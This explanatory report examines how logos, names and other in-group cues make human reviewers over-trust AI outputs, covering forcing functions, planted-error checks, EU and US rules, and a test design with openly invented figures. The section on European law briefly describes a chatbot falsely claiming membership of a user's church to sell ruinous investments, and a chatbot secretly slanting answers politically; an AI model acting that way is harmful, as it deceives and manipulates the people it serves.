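A reviewer who expects a system to be right may still catch an error if something makes them think before accepting its answer. Designers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty decisions. AI review software can have reviewers record their own answer before it shows them the system's. A name or logo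 that appears only with the system's answer can't influence what the reviewer has already written.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce over-reliance on AI more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. But three kinds of forcing function failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients might become violent. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to trust an AI because of its logo.

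Committing to an answer may also make people reluctant to change it. The participants whose accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8% had all answered alone first. Pride in their first answers could explain why they gained so little from a better adviser, but this was not tested because no group saw the AI's answers immediately.

Whether a first judgement is worth recording depends on how good it is. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) analyses an experiment on online misinformation in which some people saw an AI's verdict before forming their own impression and others saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people's own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time. Suppose that true and false items are equally common and that people and the AI make their mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

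(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.485 / 0.515) ≈ 2.8

or a probability of about 74%. A person's own impression is almost worthless here, and making them record it wastes their time. If people were right 80% of the time, the odds would be 3 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.75, a probability of about 43%. Each disagreement would then be well worth a second look.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes research in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A reviewer who answers every question before seeing the AI's answer also loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could limit both problems by asking for a first judgement only on a random sample of outputs and on the riskiest ones.

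The method also needs a task with a short answer, such as a diagnosis or a mark. Reviewers can't be expected to write 2,000 lines of code just to compare them with the system's version. For long outputs, software could instead ask reviewers for one reason the output might be wrong before they approve it, which has also reduced over-reliance.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

An organisation can estimate how often its reviewers miss errors by adding outputs with known mistakes to their ordinary work. It records which mistakes the reviewers catch and removes the rest before they can do any damage. Airport security uses a version of this method, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

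Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and also finds 12 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 16, and the reviewer missed about four. With only 40 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 60% to 86%, so the total number of genuine errors could be from 14 to 20. A manager should therefore pool results across a team before drawing conclusions about a new logo or assistant name.

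Planted errors also let the organisation give reviewers immediate feedback, because it already knows the right answers. A reviewer who knows that some outputs contain deliberate mistakes has a reason to keep looking, even if they think the assistant itself is excellent.

But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the person who writes them chooses obvious mistakes. Errors that the system made and someone caught earlier are more realistic. Reviewers may also resent the method as a trap, particularly if managers use the scores to discipline people. And every planted error takes up review time, so an organisation that adds 40 to a batch of 1,000 outputs increases the workload by 4%.

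### What European law covers

Neither European nor American rules mention group cues by name, but several could apply to them.

| Rule | Applies from | In-group cue it would most clearly reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques | 2 February 2025 | A false claim of membership that leads to significant harm |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | A machine that poses as a human member of the user's group |
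| EU rules on human oversight of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A name or logo that makes reviewers rely on the system too much |
| US federal rules on buying language models | 11 December 2025 | A partisan slant that the user did not ask for and can't readily see |

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

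The ban is unlikely to cover an employer's genuine logo on a chatbot, because the logo deceives nobody about who provides the chatbot. It is much more likely to cover a chatbot that falsely claims to belong to the user's church in order to sell ruinous investments. The law firm Freshfields cites a similar example from the Commission's guidelines, in which a chatbot uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative. Freshfields also notes that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban, so it is debatable whether the ban covers a system that picked up users' dialects in training because people responded well to them.

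The duty to disclose that a system is an AI has applied since August. A 2026 amendment gave the makers of some existing systems until 2 December to mark the content those systems generate, but it did not delay the disclosure duty for systems that talk to people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Users who know they are talking to a machine are less likely to believe that it is a fellow nurse. But the machine can still seem to be on their side, and the duty doesn't require an employer to reveal who made the model in a system that carries the employer's logo.

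The oversight rules are the most relevant to missed errors. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, employment or border control. The current wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, override them and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

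Reviewers who relied too much on a system because of its logo would be showing automation bias as the AI Act uses the term. It is less clear what a provider would have to do about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat the duty as only telling people that the bias exists. They argue that it should be read as requiring measures that reduce over-reliance. They also warn that reviewers may overcorrect and discount good outputs, harming the people affected by the decisions.

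Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls on providers, while the organisation using the system controls much of what causes automation bias, such as workload and training. A logo could change who is responsible, because under the Act an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market normally takes over the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments generally require the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failures and to give it access for testing. A nurse who assumes that her hospital stands behind a diagnostic system with its logo would then be partly right. The rule doesn't help users of most ordinary office chatbots, which aren't high-risk.

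When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer provides less protection if the same cue affects both. If each reviewer independently misses 40% of errors, 16% get past both. If an in-group cue raises each reviewer's miss rate to 50%, 25% get past both, which is an increase of more than half, compared with a quarter for a single reviewer.

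The 2026 amendments weakened staff training as a safeguard. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### American rules on political neutrality

The nearest American rules, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), cover only what the federal government buys. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued them to carry out the 2025 order against "woke AI". They direct agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

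Agencies must put these terms into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The Department of Energy (2026) passed on the requirements in a May letter. National security systems are exempt, and the rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

A chatbot that secretly slanted its answers towards one party would break the neutrality principle. The principle allows a slant that the user requests, which fits the idea of allowing personas only on request, but it also seems to allow one that the user can readily see, even though an open political identity raises trust among people who share it. The rules don't cover accents, team names or an agency's own seal.

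For some uses, agencies can also ask vendors for a model's system prompt, the standing instructions in which a company would usually describe a persona. They can ask whether any training took place abroad and, if so, in which country. These answers go to purchasing officials, so an agency can learn where a system comes from without showing its reviewers a national label.

Hickok (2026) objects that the rules let vendors evaluate themselves and require little scrutiny of existing contracts. A more important limitation for group cues is that the bias tests OMB suggests, such as comparing a model's answers to pairs of political prompts, examine only the content of the model's answers. A model could pass them all and still have a name or voice that makes staff check its work less carefully.

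### A test before deployment

Before introducing a system, an organisation can test whether in-group cues affect how reviewers judge the system's outputs. It needs outputs known to be right or wrong, reviewers like those who will do the real work, and three versions of the screen, one with an in-group cue, one with an out-group cue and one with no cue. Each reviewer sees only one version, chosen at random, and each output appears equally often in all three.

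The cues can be true. For example, a hospital that has customised a model rented from a foreign company can tell some reviewers that its own staff adapted the assistant and others that a foreign company built the underlying model. A third group sees only the name "System 4".

The table shows invented results. The last two columns apply them to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| Cue | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Errors missed | Right outputs rejected |
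|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 50% | 93% | 50 | 63 |
| None | 40% | 89% | 40 | 99 |
| Out-group | 30% | 84% | 30 | 144 |

The in-group cue makes reviewers miss ten more errors, but they also reject 36 fewer correct outputs. The cue does more harm than good if a missed error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a needless rejection. A missed error is almost certainly that much worse in a hospital, but it may not be for suggested email subject lines.

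The figures also show whether the cue affected reviewers' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers measure this ability with

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In this example d′ is about 1.5 under all three cues. Reviewers were equally good at spotting errors each time, and the cue changed only how ready they were to accept an output. Feedback or a reliability figure might correct that. If d′ had fallen under the in-group cue, reviewers would probably have been reading less carefully, and a forced first judgement or planted errors would make more sense.

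Testing reviewers with known errors also addresses a difficulty in enforcing the European rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers recognise automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that it is often hard to say what the unbiased decision would have been. In this test the organisation knows which outputs are wrong, so a regulator could limit how many more of them reviewers may accept because of a cue.

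The test is expensive, mainly because it needs many reviewers. Detecting a rise in missed errors from 40% to 50% takes about 385 reviewers per version if each sees one planted error, or about 108 if each sees ten and a reviewer's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. Showing that a cue is harmless takes more reviewers. The organisation would need about 460 per version, even with ten errors each, to establish that the cue changes missed errors by less than five percentage points in either direction. Few employers have that many, so developers or regulators would have to pool results from several organisations.
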